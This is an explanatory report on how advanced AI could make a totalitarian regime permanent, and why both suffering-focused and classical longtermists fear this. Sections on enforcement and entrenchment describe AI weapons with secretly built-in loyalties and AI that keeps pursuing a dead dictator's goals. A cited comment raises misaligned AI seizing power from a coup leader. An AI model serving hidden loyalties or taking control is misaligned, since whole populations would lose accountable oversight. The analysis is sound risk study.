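# Permanent tyranny as a shared concern of suffering-focused and classical utilitarian longtermists

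## Two longtermist views and what they want from the future

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists disagree about what would make that future good. Some hope for a large and happy civilisation and fear anything that might prevent it, especially human extinction. Others prioritise preventing suffering and worry more about futures in which civilisation survives but goes terribly wrong. Writers in both groups consider a permanent worldwide dictatorship one of the worst possible outcomes, particularly if it is run by cruel people with advanced AI.

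Longtermism differs from ordinary long-range planning in its time scale. People who ask for foresight about climate change or poverty usually mean decades, perhaps a century. Longtermists take seriously the idea that the right choice today may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). The philosopher William MacAskill rests the case on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better (listed in Plant's review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*). In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill defend a more demanding version, in which far-future effects matter most to how good our options are.

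You can accept all of this without thinking it good to add happy people to the world. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, points out that Greaves and MacAskill offer a second argument for their conclusion, based on raising the well-being of the large population that may exist in any case. This leaves room for longtermists who see little or no value in a larger future population.

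### Adding up happiness and suffering

A classical utilitarian ranks outcomes by H − S, where H is total happiness and S is total suffering. One unit of happiness cancels one unit of suffering, no matter who feels them or when, and a new happy life adds to the total just as an improvement to an existing life does. In this report, a classical longtermist is a longtermist who gives happiness and suffering equal weight and so sees great value in a large, happy future.

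Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give the prevention of suffering primary or special importance. The strictest is pure negative utilitarianism, on which happiness has no value of its own. A future with S units of suffering is worth −S, so the best possible score is zero. Other views count happiness but give suffering more weight. They value a future at H − kS, where H is the amount of happiness and k is greater than one. If k is 10, it takes ten units of happiness to make up for one of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) calls k the "normative exchange rate". A third group of views holds that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering past some threshold of agony, though milder suffering, such as headaches and disappointments, may be traded against pleasures.

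The same organisation's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) argues for such views mostly through thought experiments. In one, you can either fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to another planet and help a thousand miserable beings who already live there. Many people would help the thousand first. In another, you choose between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect experience machine. Choosing death suggests that, for you at least, the bliss does not outweigh the torture. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) gives a simpler case in which you are walking past a house where somebody is in torturous pain that you could relieve at no risk to yourself, and it is hard to think of a reason that would justify walking on.

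Some people would take the week of torture, as the Center on Long-Term Risk admits. It replies that accepting a trade for yourself doesn't entitle you to impose it on others. If a computer ran disconnected moments of experience, a tenth of them the pain of walking barefoot on hot sand and the rest the pleasure of a swim, nobody in the sand moments would get to swim. Whether the bundle is "worth it" is much less clear than it would be for one person crossing a beach. These cases show that many people are drawn to an asymmetry between happiness and suffering, but they don't prove that it is correct. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has defended symmetry, and Hilary Greaves has noted that calling the creation of happy lives merely neutral can lead to paradoxes that are difficult to escape.

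Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives another argument for the third sort of view, one that relies less on a single gut reaction. The first premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that adding happy lives, however many, makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living come with them. So for any number of happy lives, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. By the first premise, the tortured lives are worse than those slightly bad lives, so they must outweigh the happy lives too. This holds however many happy lives there are, so no happy population is large enough to outweigh the torture.

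The derivation assumes that "worse than" is transitive and that adding the same unaffected people to two outcomes does not change which is better. According to a *Summary* of the paper, Mogensen finds both assumptions too basic to give up. If we also assume that any two populations can be ranked against each other, the result becomes stronger: there is some depth of suffering that nothing can compensate for, not just some number of tortured lives. A classical utilitarian can avoid the result by denying the first premise and saying that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than the torture. This position is consistent, but many people find it very hard to believe.

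Few people with suffering-focused views care only about suffering, which is all that the formula −S counts. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, most such views are pluralistic, meaning that other things matter too, but suffering comes first or counts for more.

### Existential risk, s-risk and lock-in

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People tend to leave out the second half when they use the term casually. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, and humanity survives in at least some versions of three of them. It may permanently stagnate before reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*,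 divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation remains intact but is stuck in a terrible form.

Ord describes all three as cases of lock-in, a state in which values or a power structure stay fixed for a very long time and hardly anyone can change them. The term is neutral, since decent values could be locked in too, though many longtermists would distrust even that.

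An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering far greater than all suffering on Earth so far. The suffering may be deliberate, a by-product of pursuing some other aim, or caused by no agent at all.

Some s-risks are not existential risks in the ordinary sense, though LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* classifies them as a subset of existential risks under Bostrom's original definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so humanity keeps almost all of its potential and has not suffered an existential catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Yet 10^25 wretched lives are vastly more than Earth has ever held. A sudden and painless extinction, by contrast, would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical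 suffering. The two categories overlap when a future contains suffering on that scale and has also permanently lost most of its potential.

### The quarrel over extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

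Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, the future would contain at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. His estimate of future lives rises to 10^52 if he includes space settlement and minds running on computers. His rule of thumb for impartial altruists, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He states the assumptions behind this arithmetic: a life usually has significant positive value, values add up across lives, and it doesn't matter whether a person exists already or will exist later. He also concedes that some extinctions may be "relatively benign" on some theories of value.

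Suffering-focused longtermists tend to reject one or more of those assumptions. For many of them extinction is not clearly the worst outcome, and some doubt that preventing it does good at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. A few tickets pay out in utopia, many in great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some in suffering without precedent. Whether to buy depends on a simple comparison. In the notation above, a surviving civilisation has positive expected value only if

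expected H ÷ expected S > k.

Suppose the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is 100 to 1. The classical longtermist, with a k of 1, should strongly want survival, and someone with a k of 1,000 should not. At a million to one, both should want it, so part of their disagreement is about facts. The Center says some notable effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) have suggested a million to one in conversation. It thinks the ratio is greater than one and plausibly quite a bit larger, if one weighs extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally, but that a million is far too high. It points to factory farming, where better technology has so far meant more suffering, and to the uncertainty in any model of the distant future. It adds that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely, enormously good futures, so the median future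 looks less promising than the average.

A better forecast of H would not settle the matter for people who deny that happiness can ever outweigh the worst suffering. In a passage quoted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on "The weight of suffering"*, Mogensen writes that the view he derives appears to support the desirability of human extinction, or even the extinction of all sentient life. He regards this as the view's most serious drawback.

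In practice the two views are less opposed than that. Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing s-risks, gives several reasons in the footnotes to his short essay *Common ground for longtermists* (2020). Efforts to prevent nuclear war or pandemics may also make the world more stable, which plausibly helps reduce suffering. If humanity died out, an alien civilisation with worse values might settle the space humanity would have settled. And a person can give suffering foremost priority and still value the preservation of humanity on other grounds.

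### The claim of common ground

Baumann wrote the essay because he thought that arguments about extinction were crowding out everything else. He proposes asking what longtermists want for the future if civilisation does not go extinct. He finds that almost all of them can agree on a good deal, including better values, less conflict and more careful foresight about technology.

Baumann discusses tyranny under the heading of improving the political system. He writes that harmful individuals and ideologies might become dominant, which could lead to a permanent lock-in of a totalitarian power structure. Past totalitarian regimes were temporary and local, but a stable global dictatorship may become possible. He is especially worried about leaders with malevolent personality traits, which can also do significant harm outside totalitarian states. He concludes that efforts to reduce malevolence or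 to prevent such a lock-in "seem valuable from many perspectives", though he says it isn't clear how tractable work on political systems would be. He doesn't explain in this brief passage why each camp should agree.

Althaus and Baumann (2020) give reasons in a longer article from the same year, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They use "malevolent" for people with highly elevated traits such as psychopathy and sadism. They ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with a highly capable AI that does what he wants and the technology to live forever by uploading his mind to a computer. Permanent rule by a malevolent global dictator, they write, would "clearly qualify as an existential risk" because it would end any prospect of a more valuable future. They add that it would also be a significant s-risk, because nobody would be left to keep the dictator's sadistic tendencies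 in check.

Baumann contributed to both texts and writes from the suffering-focused side, so they aren't independent evidence that the two groups share this concern. Ord's inclusion of unrecoverable dystopia among the existential catastrophes is better evidence. The s-risk and existential-risk labels also rest on different facts about the regime. It is an s-risk because of what an unchecked sadist might do, and the amount of suffering would depend on the ruler and the means available. It is an existential risk only if it never ends. Bostrom's chart of risks places an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential category.

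## Stable totalitarianism, and how AI could make it last

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. Whether one could last forever depends largely on what ended the earlier ones, and on whether a ruler with advanced AI could keep it from happening again.

### What makes a regime totalitarian

In a democracy, people can vote their rulers out. An authoritarian ruler takes that power away but may leave much of the rest of life alone. People can still run a shop, go to church and grumble to their relatives, as long as they don't organise against the government. A totalitarian ruler wants to control business, religion and private conversation too.

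The sociologist Juan Linz is most associated with the middle category. The political scientist James Loxton explains in Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators* that "authoritarian" used to describe a type of person, one who preferred obedience to liberty. Linz, who had lived through the Spanish Civil War and then under Franco, saw that Franco's Spain was not a democracy but was also quite different from Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union.

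During the Carter presidency, Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that in some countries the United States could only back an authoritarian regime or watch a much worse totalitarian one replace it. Her critics on the left rejected the distinction and called both kinds of regime "autocratic". *Why We Need Totalitarianism* (The American Interest, 2015) argues that Kirkpatrick was more right than wrong, because formerly totalitarian countries in Central and Eastern Europe have followed a different path from formerly authoritarian ones.

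In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. People don't want to be remade, so totalitarian rulers have to threaten them, and make the threats believable by carrying them out on a massive scale. They also need an official ideology, a leader to interpret it, control of the media to spread it and a party of early converts to put it into practice. Running the economy gives them resources and makes everyone depend on the state for a living.

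Caplan admits this description is too simple. Many people join the party for the perks, and after the founding generation the leaders care more about keeping control than about remaking human nature. A regime can also stop being totalitarian without becoming free. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping played down ideology in daily life and in effect privatised farming. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan classes it as authoritarian rather than totalitarian from then on.

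Stephen Clare gives a shorter definition in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), an article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He describes totalitarianism as a form of autocracy marked by the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state. A reader of the article's forum copy pointed out that this might leave out a state that gave some freedoms to millions of people while enslaving or torturing most of humanity. This is a good objection, because longtermists would have as much reason to fear that state as one that oppressed everybody, and the mechanisms described below don't depend on the ruler treating all subjects alike.

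### How long is stable?

Clare introduces stable totalitarianism as a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or forever, though elsewhere he allows for centuries. Caplan uses a threshold of a thousand years when he puts a number on the risk. The term here covers totalitarian rule that lasts for many centuries, for millennia or forever. At the short end of that range, a regime that fell after eight hundred years would have ruined the lives of about thirty generations, but humanity might still recover and have a good future.

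It's easy to confuse stable totalitarianism with three other things, one of which is an ordinary long dictatorship. A regime is stable in the sense meant here only if the usual causes of collapse no longer threaten it much. The Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 years when Clare wrote, about as long as the communists ruled Russia, but nothing guarantees that it will still be in power in another 76.

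World government is also distinct from stable totalitarianism. A world government could be democratic, and Caplan expects that any real one would start out that way, though he worries about what it might become. Stable totalitarianism doesn't require a world government either, since a regime could in principle last for millennia inside one country.

Lock-in can also happen without a tyrant. One of the definitions in *What is lock-in* comes from the physicist Jess Riedel, who builds on Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, fills that role and its values don't change over time, Riedel counts those values as locked in. An AI that enforced free speech and fair elections for a million years would meet his definition without tyrannising anybody, though people might come to resent it. Tyranny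 can also last without locked-in values. A party could lock in its power and rule by terror for a thousand years while its doctrine changed every century.

### Emergence, domination, entrenchment

Clare divides the path to a ruined future into three steps. A totalitarian regime has to arise (emergence), gain control of the whole world or a large share of it (domination), and make its hold permanent (entrenchment).

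Of the conditions for stable totalitarianism, the emergence of a totalitarian regime is the easiest to meet. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocracies. A fifth of all countries are closed autocracies, where citizens can't vote for the country's leaders or legislature. Most of these aren't totalitarian, but the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago, and Clare sees no reason to expect dictators to stop emerging within the next few decades.

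Domination is harder. At their height the Mongols ruled about 30 per cent of the world's people and the British Empire about 25 per cent. Communist governments ruled roughly a third in the mid-1980s, though never as one state. Hardly anyone has tried to conquer large territories in the past fifty years, but Clare doesn't find that very reassuring after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A totalitarian party could also gain power without conquest. The Nazis gained most of their power by taking over Germany, and a party that took over one of today's great powers, or a future global institution with real enforcement powers, would start from a much stronger position than they did.

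No totalitarian regime has come close to entrenching itself. Clare says one or more of three forces have always brought such regimes down: outside enemies, internal resistance, and the difficulty of handing power to a successor who will preserve the system. Succession problems include gradual drift, in which nobody overthrows the regime but each generation of leaders believes in it a little less.

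### Why the earlier regimes fell

Caplan thinks most of the evidence suggests that these regimes were short-lived because the world got lucky, not because they were bound to be. He admits that there are few cases to learn from, and that the collapses of the Soviet bloc regimes were so interconnected that they count as about one data point.

Nazi Germany is Caplan's clearest example. It lasted less than thirteen years, and only a crushing military defeat ended it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and popular pressure didn't push him into a war he couldn't win. His generals in particular favoured a less aggressive policy. Caplan concludes that with a more cautious foreign policy Hitler would probably have remained dictator for life.

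After that the Nazis would have met the problem of succession, which undid the Soviet Union. Stalin ruled until he died. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, kept the basic structure but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. This demoralised believers everywhere, because even the party now admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant. The leaders who later removed Khrushchev suppressed discussion of the party's past, but they were ageing, and it got harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms snowballed, the satellite states collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

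Caplan thinks communism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. Many people in the West would say it simply didn't work, but he points out that Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions of their subjects were starving, and that the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the Politburo could have avoided the collapse if it had considered only hardliners for leader in 1985. That's a strong claim about a single decision, and a hardliner might only have delayed the end. But the sequence of events does suggest that the beliefs of a few leaders affected the regimes' survival more than their subjects' misery did.

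Those beliefs changed partly because leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel and notice. A totalitarian government can cut off foreign contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, which protects the next generation of leaders from unwelcome ideas. But isolation also keeps out useful ideas, and a country that can't borrow technology eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours could remove its government at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this choice between openness and isolation the totalitarian dilemma.

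North Korea has coped with the dilemma longer than he might have predicted, through more than one succession. In the comments on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, part of a reading group Caplan ran on Orwell, one reader suggested that family rule might be the reason, because most dictators get rid of anyone as ruthless as they are and so tend to have milder successors, while a father can choose and train an equally brutal son. Another reader doubted that families select for brutality so well. With only one such dynasty, it's hard to tell.

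Caplan thinks a dictator could escape the dilemma if there were no free countries left. With no other country to envy or fall behind, a world totalitarian state could stagnate. Stagnation might even help it last, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that might threaten us". He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, could be almost as stable, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies.

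### Removing the outside enemy

The most direct way for AI to protect a regime from foreign powers is to make it much stronger than they are. According to Clare, AI systems could process battlefield information faster than human staff, coordinate large numbers of autonomous weapons, pick out targets more accurately and disable enemy equipment with cyberattacks. They could also speed up research, so that a small lead in AI becomes a large lead in weapons. Ordinary technological progress gave the United States advantages in precision weapons and computing that proved overwhelming in the Gulf War.

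Bostrom calls a lead big enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. A state that had one might not need to fight, since it could threaten its rivals until they gave up control of their most important systems. To keep its advantage, the regime would monitor research everywhere and destroy any project that could threaten it early on. This matters for permanence because the lead would protect the regime only until others caught up.

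Caplan doubts that the lead would hold. When Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country subjugate the rest, he replied that modern communications made it highly implausible for the first mover to keep a monopoly long enough. Rivals can learn of a breakthrough and copy it. Whether he's right depends largely on the speed of progress. If AI-driven research gave the leader ten years' progress in one year, a rival six months behind could be five years behind militarily. If progress were slower, or if several countries reached the same point together, his objection would look much stronger. He was writing in 2008, and his estimate of the overall risk doesn't give much weight to AI-enabled conquest.

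### Enforcement without willing soldiers

A dictator depends on ministers, officers, police and clerks to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, delay or leak an order. Clare notes that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they considered unjust or tyrannical. If a ruler needs twenty garrison commanders to fire on a crowd, and each is 90 per cent likely to obey independently of the others, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. Real officers watch each other, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

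Autonomous weapons would replace most of those people. An intent-aligned AI, meaning one that does whatever the person or group controlling it wants, would fire when told to. A regime also needs people to read intercepted letters, keep files on suspects, decide who loses a job and run the prisons, and AI could take over much of that work. The ruler would no longer have to pay these people, persuade them or worry that they had relatives among the protesters. If machines did the productive work as well, he would also have less reason to keep the population healthy and educated.

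The replacement could begin before there is a dictatorship. The LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways an AI-enabled coup might lead to a totalitarian regime. One is "secret loyalties", objectives that someone secretly builds into AI systems for their own benefit. An army might buy autonomous weapons that appear to obey the constitution and discover during a crisis that the weapons obey someone else. The post also lists overt loyalties, enhanced surveillance and the successful alignment of AI to bad values. In that last case, a dictator could use AI that worked exactly as its makers intended.

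Caplan doubts that AI surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, even though it seems the most obvious use of AI for a police state. Stalin and Mao kept power without Orwell's telescreens. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a whole nation in fear. Secret sceptics inside the party ended the system, and even cameras in every home wouldn't have revealed what Gorbachev would do with power.

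This argument is persuasive about cameras, but AI could do more than watch people at home. Caplan himself expects that brain scans might one day screen sceptics out of the party, and Clare lists lie detection among the technologies AI could accelerate. A system that read every message an official had sent in thirty years might detect doubts the official had never voiced in public. Nobody knows how accurate such a system could be. It would also produce many false positives, because loyal people complain too, but a totalitarian ruler might not mind dismissing a hundred loyal officials to get rid of one reformer.

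Caplan adds that if drugs or genetic engineering made people docile, rulers could have their perfectly obedient society without much violence, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Such a regime could give up terror and remain stable, or its ruler may keep using terror for enjoyment.

### Keeping the ruler's goals after death

Dictators have tried to solve the succession problem by extending their own lives. Clare takes some examples from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Several Chinese emperors took immortality elixirs that probably contained lead. Kim Il-Sung put public money into longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on an effort that reportedly produced a yogurt drink. Caplan thinks that with good enough life extension, Stalin and Mao would still be in power today.

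A dictator could extend his rule beyond his death by giving an AI control of the army, the surveillance system and the computer networks, and instructing it to keep pursuing his goals. The AI wouldn't grow old, envy richer countries or face younger rivals for its job. Clare recommends *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the most extensive discussion he has seen of whether a ruler could entrench control this way. Forethought, a research organisation, lists the report under October 2022.

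The obvious worry for the dictator is that the AI's goals might change by accident over centuries, as computer memory decays and hardware wears out. Clare's answer is to make many copies, use error-correcting software and move the AI to new machines when the old ones start to fail. The simplest form of error correction is a majority vote. Store every bit of the AI three times and compare the copies at regular intervals. If one differs, overwrite it with the value the other two share. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies of the same bit fail between checks. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of that is

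3p²(1 − p) + p³, or roughly 3p² when p is small.

If p is one in a million, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. With five copies, three would have to fail together, which lowers the chance to about one in a hundred quadrillion. Checking more often also lowers p. No human institution can copy its founder's wishes from one generation to the next nearly that accurately, and successors may depart even from wishes they know, as Khrushchev did from Stalin's.

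The calculation assumes that faults are independent. A saboteur with access to every copy could change them all at once, and so could a faulty update. Voting also can't repair a mistake that was there from the start, because all the copies would share it. If training gave the AI slightly different goals from the ones the dictator intended, the regime would preserve the AI's goals instead.

Preserving the words of a goal also leaves open what they mean. An AI ordered to protect the purity of the nation might still be following that order nine hundred years later, when migration, genetic engineering and digital minds had changed what a nation is. It would have to interpret the order without being able to ask the founder what it meant. An AI that keeps learning about the world may change its interpretation over time, while one that stops learning may handle new problems badly. Caplan's point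 about stagnation applies here too, since a regime with no rivals could try to prevent new problems from arising.

### Why entrenchment might fail

Clare thinks stable totalitarianism is possible but far from the most likely outcome. A dictator who wanted to rule forever would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and anticipate social and technological changes that nobody can foresee. People outside the regime would have strong reasons to stop the attempt, and in at least some scenarios they would see it coming.

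Technology could also help people resist totalitarian rule. People behind the Iron Curtain used fax machines and photocopiers to learn about life elsewhere and to organise, the opposite of what Orwell predicted for new technology. AI might also help, but while a photocopier works equally well for anyone who owns one, the most capable AI systems need huge amounts of computing power that a government can find and seize.

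Dictators also make terrible mistakes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States. Caplan blames such mistakes partly on the concentration of power and partly on fear, because drawing attention to a looming disaster sounds like dissent. AI advisers could give warnings without fear. But a vain ruler could easily have them trained to agree with him, and then he would again go without warnings, with no general left who was brave enough to contradict him.

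The ruler could also lose control of the AI. In a comment on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a reader argued that anyone who seizes power with AI probably makes it very easy for misaligned systems, ones with goals of their own, to seize it instead. Whoever leads the coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. The soldiers and clerks whose cooperation the ruler would otherwise have needed are also the people who could have shut the AI down. This is a real obstacle to permanent human tyranny, but if the AI took over, the subjects would still live under an unaccountable ruler.

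Some of the doubt concerns the argument itself. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century could be the most important in history, in part because AI might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls this idea one of the weakest parts of his case and his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Showing that AI could remove the three forces that toppled earlier regimes doesn't rule out a fourth emerging in the next ten thousand years. The record of totalitarian government covers only about one century, so it's a poor guide to what weakens such governments over longer periods.

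### One country is lost

Most of these obstacles apply to a regime that wants to rule the whole world. A less ambitious regime could try to keep what it already has. In this scenario, which Clare calls "one country is lost", the government of a large country uses surveillance, AI and other technologies to repress its own population indefinitely. It doesn't have to be the first to develop these technologies, because it can buy, copy or steal them later. The leaks that Caplan expects to erase a would-be conqueror's lead would therefore help a dictator who only wants to keep power at home.

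Caplan's dilemma is the main reason to think such a regime would eventually fall. Either it learns from its free neighbours and its leaders lose faith, or it shuts them out and becomes too weak to defend itself. AI might offer a way round this. The regime could import foreign technology and let AI systems study it, develop it and run the government with it, while very few people in the country ever met a foreigner. The regime would gain foreign knowledge without exposing anyone whose loyalty it could weaken. The country would still need to be strong enough to deter an invasion, but this requires much less strength than military supremacy.

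The neighbours may also not try very hard. Clare expects most countries to oppose a rising totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for them, but autocracies sometimes cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War. Democracies may decide that a war of liberation isn't worth fighting, particularly against a state that has nuclear weapons and has stopped expanding. That may well be the right decision when judged over a few decades. But if the regime can't collapse from within and every generation makes the same decision, its subjects will never be freed.

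Clare points out that a totalitarian government in one of today's most powerful countries could influence how humanity governs space, and so might in expectation control a significant share of the future. He thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to affect the long term. The rest of humanity could still flourish alongside such a regime, and most of the value of the future might survive.

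### How likely is it?

Caplan and Clare have both estimated the risk, but they estimate the probability of different events. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He calls the figure guesswork but argues that explicit numbers make disagreements clearer. He also says how it would change if he learned certain things about the future.

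| What Caplan assumes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall in a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan's estimate depends mostly on whether the world unifies politically. His figures also imply that the chance of a single world state is at most 20 per cent (5 ÷ 25), because he puts the risk under such a state at 25 per cent and the total risk at only 5 per cent. Someone who thought AI made unification by force much more likely than that would have to raise the 5 per cent, even if they agreed with him about everything else.

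Clare's calculation covers roughly the next century and has three steps, each of which takes the previous one as given:

- a 25% chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible;
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use them to entrench their rule;
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125, or 1 in 320. Clare rounds this to 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. This is the probability that somebody gains a decisive advantage and successfully entrenches their rule. The calculation has no step for whether that ruler is cruel.

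Clare is pretty uncertain about all three inputs. The 25 per cent chance of an attempt looks low. Half the world's countries are autocracies, some of their rulers have already spent public money trying to live longer, and only one of them would have to be tempted by the technology in a hundred years. Raising that chance to 75 per cent brings the total to about 0.9 per cent. The 5 per cent chance of success is harder to judge. Clare sets it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate doesn't justify ignoring the problem.

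A much smaller figure, 1 in 30,000, also circulates in online discussion of the article. It comes from an earlier version of the calculation, in which Clare multiplied a 10 per cent chance that someone invents an AI system giving its controller a decisive edge, a 3 per cent chance that the first state to have it is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1 per cent chance that this state entrenches itself forever. 80,000 Hours has since updated the article in response to feedback. The figure changed partly because the event being estimated changed, since the totalitarian state no longer has to be the first to have the system. But a hundredfold revision by the same author is a fair sign of how little evidence constrains these numbers.

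Caplan's 5 per cent over ten centuries averages about 0.5 per cent a century, which is close to Clare's 0.3 per cent mostly by coincidence. Caplan expects world government to emerge gradually over a few centuries, so he would put less of the risk in this century. He also thinks it highly implausible that one country could use an AI breakthrough to take over the world, whereas Clare thinks most plausible routes to stable totalitarianism, and possibly all of them, involve advanced AI.

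Neither figure clearly includes the case where only one country is lost. Caplan's is about a world government, and the last step of Clare's calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime that stays within its borders might not need. Clare's first two steps multiply to 6.25 per cent, so if we keep them, the risk of permanent tyranny over part of the world exceeds 1 per cent when the chance of success is above 16 per cent. A chance that high doesn't seem far-fetched, given that the Kims have ruled North Korea for three-quarters of a century without any of this technology. The risk would be higher still if it included regimes that aren't strictly totalitarian but are driven by ideological fanaticism, which combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means.

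## Malevolent traits in people who hold power

Clare's estimate of the risk of permanent tyranny does not specify what the tyrant would be like. He might enjoy cruelty, or he might sincerely believe he was saving the world from evil people. How much his subjects suffered would depend a good deal on his character. Psychologists have mostly studied cruel and callous personalities in people who will fill in a questionnaire or sit for an interview, which dictators rarely do. Most claims about dictators' personalities therefore extrapolate from studies of students, prisoners and managers, who have far less power.

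### The dark tetrad and the dark factor

Psychologists call Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy the dark triad. Adding sadism gives the dark tetrad. Althaus and Baumann use these four traits to describe what Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had in common:

- Machiavellianism is a habit of deceiving and manipulating people for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
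- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a constant need for admiration and little empathy.
- Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt, and often leads to violence or crime.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors* found that the three older traits overlap but differ enough to be worth measuring separately. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed in 2018 that the overlap comes from a general "dark factor", or D. Psychologists infer general intelligence in a similar way, because people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles. D is a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, despite or because of the harm to others, while holding beliefs that justify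 it. One person might express it through fraud and another through cruelty. But D doesn't fully capture any single trait, and a vain ruler would probably treat his subjects quite differently from a sadistic one.

Psychopathy includes both coldness (cruelty, manipulation and a lack of guilt) and poor self-control. *What is malevolence?*, a 2024 article on dark traits, calls it somewhat reassuring that the two tend to occur together, since impulsive people are bad at getting and keeping power. Althaus and Baumann worry most about the exceptions, people who are cold but patient. Researchers seldom study such people because they seldom end up in prison or therapy.

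All these traits are matters of degree. A "psychopath" is someone who scores above a cut-off on a scale, so the number of psychopaths depends on the scale and the cut-off. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), whose results the 2024 article reports, pooled 16 samples with a total of 11,497 adults in Western countries and estimated that 4.5 per cent were psychopaths (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.9). Their estimate was 1.2 per cent when they used only the best-known clinical checklist, which critics say gives too much weight to criminal behaviour. Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder vary even more. In one survey of 43,093 Americans, the rate was 6.2 per cent when at least one symptom had to cause problems in a person's life, and 1 per cent when every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause problems.

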